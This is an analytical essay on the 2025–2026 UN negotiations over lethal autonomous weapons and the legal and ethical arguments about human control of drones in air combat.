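Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

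The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the experts' draft as of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said that states should, among other things:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning during the mission
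- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or deactivate itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

No item on the list requires a person to approve or veto each shot. The "and/or" makes a remote kill switch optional even in this draft, because a drone with a timer but no way to receive a recall order could comply.

The experts adopted a weaker final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records several complaints. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and of clear language against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.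 Weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called such language essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). France's delegate said the group still had to discuss limits on a system that changes its own mission parameters.

The wording of the standard also seems to have changed. Several delegates, including the American one, now spoke of "control and human judgment". Because "human" modifies only "judgment" in this phrase, a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control.

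The other clauses apply only to weapons that meet the definition, so the definition's wording matters as well. In November 2024 the experts' provisional definition covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The legal scholar Sari (2026) quotes a later version from the group's chair that requires a system to "identify, select, and engage". A drone that relies on a distant radar crew to identify hostile aircraft might fall outside the later version even if it chooses among them and fires without approval.

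The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how he read the final definition before the group adopted it, according to another United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, so it would cover a drone with an autonomous mode even if nobody meant to use that mode. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked themselves, such as one formation, from a category within which the system chooses. On that reading, a drone sent to attack "every fighter that enters this area in the next hour" is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive is less clear about that case.

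### The November 2026 conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and that nine states abstained, including China. In December 2023, the United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by 152 votes to 4.

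Fewer states support a treaty than the 163 that voted for negotiations. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. At least 33 of the states that voted for negotiations are therefore not on the coalition's list.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates carried on informally. They reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The experts will "elaborate" an instrument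 and report back in 2028.

The conference's president said that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Nobody has ruled one out, but any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

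### What each side wants

At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, in which states would clarify how existing law applies and voluntarily share their practices. The United States then proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia's delegate went further, saying that existing law already covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

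China's position is less clear. Its delegate supported developing rules by consensus, and a French analyst quoted by Excélsior describes its position as calculated ambiguity, since it favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured". In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding a recall button would be enough to make it acceptable.

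The United Kingdom's delegate asked for a mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries resisting binding rules. Brazil had said that simply continuing the talks would be unacceptable, but the states that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people. It worries that negotiators are focusing so much on compliance with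 existing law that they are neglecting meaningful human control.

The campaign points to a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. That takes 65 states, and 66 have said they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text. But some of them may not want to negotiate without the major military powers. Singapore's delegate argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. The landmine treaty is a partial counterexample. The United States never joined it but, as WGCU notes, over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

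### Civilians and proportionality

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that machines cannot understand "contextual signals" as a human can, for example when a soldier is wounded or wants to surrender.

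Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that software does not need such understanding if people use it only against targets that are easy to recognise. The ICRC partly accepts this, since its proposal would still allow attacks on missiles and warships. Testing is needed to establish whether software can recognise a particular target in bad weather or when the enemy uses decoys.

No sensor can measure proportionality, so someone has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bomber is worth, and whether destroying it is worth more when it is flying toward a city than when it is returning home. A commander can make that judgment before the mission and give the drone a limit, but the limit may be wrong an hour later. This is a good reason to keep missions short, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve every shot.

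### Who is responsible for a mistake

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers of an autonomous weapon that commits an atrocity may have warned that it was unpredictable. The commander did not choose the attack and may not have been able to foresee it. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using such weapons would be wrong.

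The most convincing reply is that a commander who releases a weapon they cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk, just as a driver who sets off with bad brakes is responsible for the crash. This covers recklessness, but not a case in which everyone was careful and the drone still shot down an airliner. The experts' 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but that does not make anyone guilty in such a case, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness.

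The same gap in responsibility can arise without autonomous weapons. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The military court-martialled only one officer, a crew member on a radar aircraft, and acquitted him. Sparrow's argument therefore works better as a warning that autonomy will make such outcomes more common than as proof that it creates a new kind of problem. Governments could make the state pay compensation regardless of fault, but this would not satisfy people who think someone should be to blame.

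### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should make the decision to kill another. On this view, a machine that kills a person by matching them to a target profile treats them as an object, even if the attack is lawful and hits the right person.

Critics answer that killing people with a shell fired from 20 miles away shows them no more respect than killing them with an autonomous weapon. The gunner does not know who they are, and they die just as painfully. Defenders of the argument can say that a person at least decided to fire that shell at that place, and could have decided not to. How much this difference matters is a question of values, and better sensors would not change the answer.

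The argument applies less directly to air combat, because the target is an aircraft. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. A drone that recognises the shape and radar signature of a fighter probably falls outside it, even though shooting the fighter down can kill its pilot. The case is clearer for a pilot who has bailed out, because the law of war protects anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and a drone would have to leave them alone.

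### Speed, jamming and rivals

One military argument against human control is that people are too slow to approve a gunshot at the merge or to stop a collision there. This supports removing the person from those decisions, but not from the decision to enter the fight, for which they may have half a minute. The case for full autonomy is strongest in defense against incoming missiles, because there is very little time to respond and nobody is on board the target.

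Jamming is a problem for any human control that needs a radio link. It is mainly an argument against relying on approvals and vetoes, because limits set beforehand still work without a link. It does not justify letting a drone choose new targets for hours after losing contact. How often an enemy could cut the link is a factual question, but air forces keep most of the evidence secret.

The third argument is that an enemy who removes the human will shoot first and win. If this is true, each side may drop its controls even though both would prefer to keep them. A treaty is the usual remedy, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce because a software change can let a drone fire without human approval while leaving its appearance the same.

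The advantage also depends on good software. An air force whose weapons hit friendly aircraft as often as Patriot missiles did in 2003 would help its enemy. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to keep some controls, though this protects their own pilots better than it protects foreign airline passengers.

### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The best-known argument for this comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who holds that a machine feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to save its own life. The crew that fired on the Tornado thought a missile was coming at them. An uncrewed fighter could fly closer for a better look, if its owner was willing to risk losing it.

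Some of the worst errors have also happened under human control. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. In a paper for the UN, the United States cites Aegis as an example of a weapon with autonomous functions that navies have used "for decades without controversy". The shootdown did cause controversy, although people had made the decision to fire.

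A lower error rate can still produce more errors if more shots are fired. Suppose human pilots pick the wrong target once in 200 shots and drones once in 1,000. If drones are so cheap and numerous that an air force fires ten times as many shots, it will hit twice as many wrong targets. Drone errors may also happen together, because a fault in shared software, unlike one pilot's fatigue, can affect every drone on the same day.

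Nobody has published the evidence needed to compare the two rates in combat. Showing that a drone errs less than once in 1,000 shots would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, by the calculation used earlier for flight termination. An enemy would then try to create situations the trials had left out.

### What is different about air combat

Air-to-air combat, like combat at sea, is one of the easier settings in which to use autonomous weapons lawfully. This is because there are far fewer civilians in the air than in a city, and most of them are in airliners that fly known routes and broadcast their identity. A fighter is also military by nature, in the ICRC's terms.

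The mistakes are rarer, but one missile can kill several hundred people. Some military aircraft also closely resemble airliners. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, so a radar or infrared sensor may not distinguish it from a civilian 737. Transponders help, but they can fail, as the Tornado's equipment did, and an enemy can imitate a civilian signal.

Pilots have also shot down friendly and civilian aircraft after seeing them up close. The F-15 pilots flew past the Black Hawks to identify them and still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. In 1983 a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. He later said he had seen its rows of windows and known it was a civilian type. Better recognition software might have helped the F-15 pilots, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the Soviet pilot was following an order to destroy it.

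Beyond visual range, a person's approval adds a check only if the person uses information the software has not used, such as airline schedules or a call to air traffic control. For a drone that hunts bombers, a rule against attacks in the area whenever an airliner is due might prevent more deaths than having a busy pilot approve an attack in eight seconds.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that tests could establish, such as how often software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, how often people do, and whether a human veto comes in time. If a drone made a tenth as many mistakes as pilots in realistic conditions, the legal objections about distinction would be much weaker. The claim that machines reduce harm would be much weaker if the drone made ten times as many mistakes as pilots.

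Other disputes would remain. A drone that never made a mistake would be acceptable to someone who cares only about the number of deaths, but not to someone who believes a human must decide on every killing. People who agree on all the facts may also disagree about how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth.

The governments in Geneva disagree most about what to do before the evidence exists. The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot predict, so users would have to show that a weapon is safe enough. Russia would restrict nothing until someone shows that existing law is inadequate. A government's position depends on whether it fears giving up a useful weapon more than letting a dangerous one spread.
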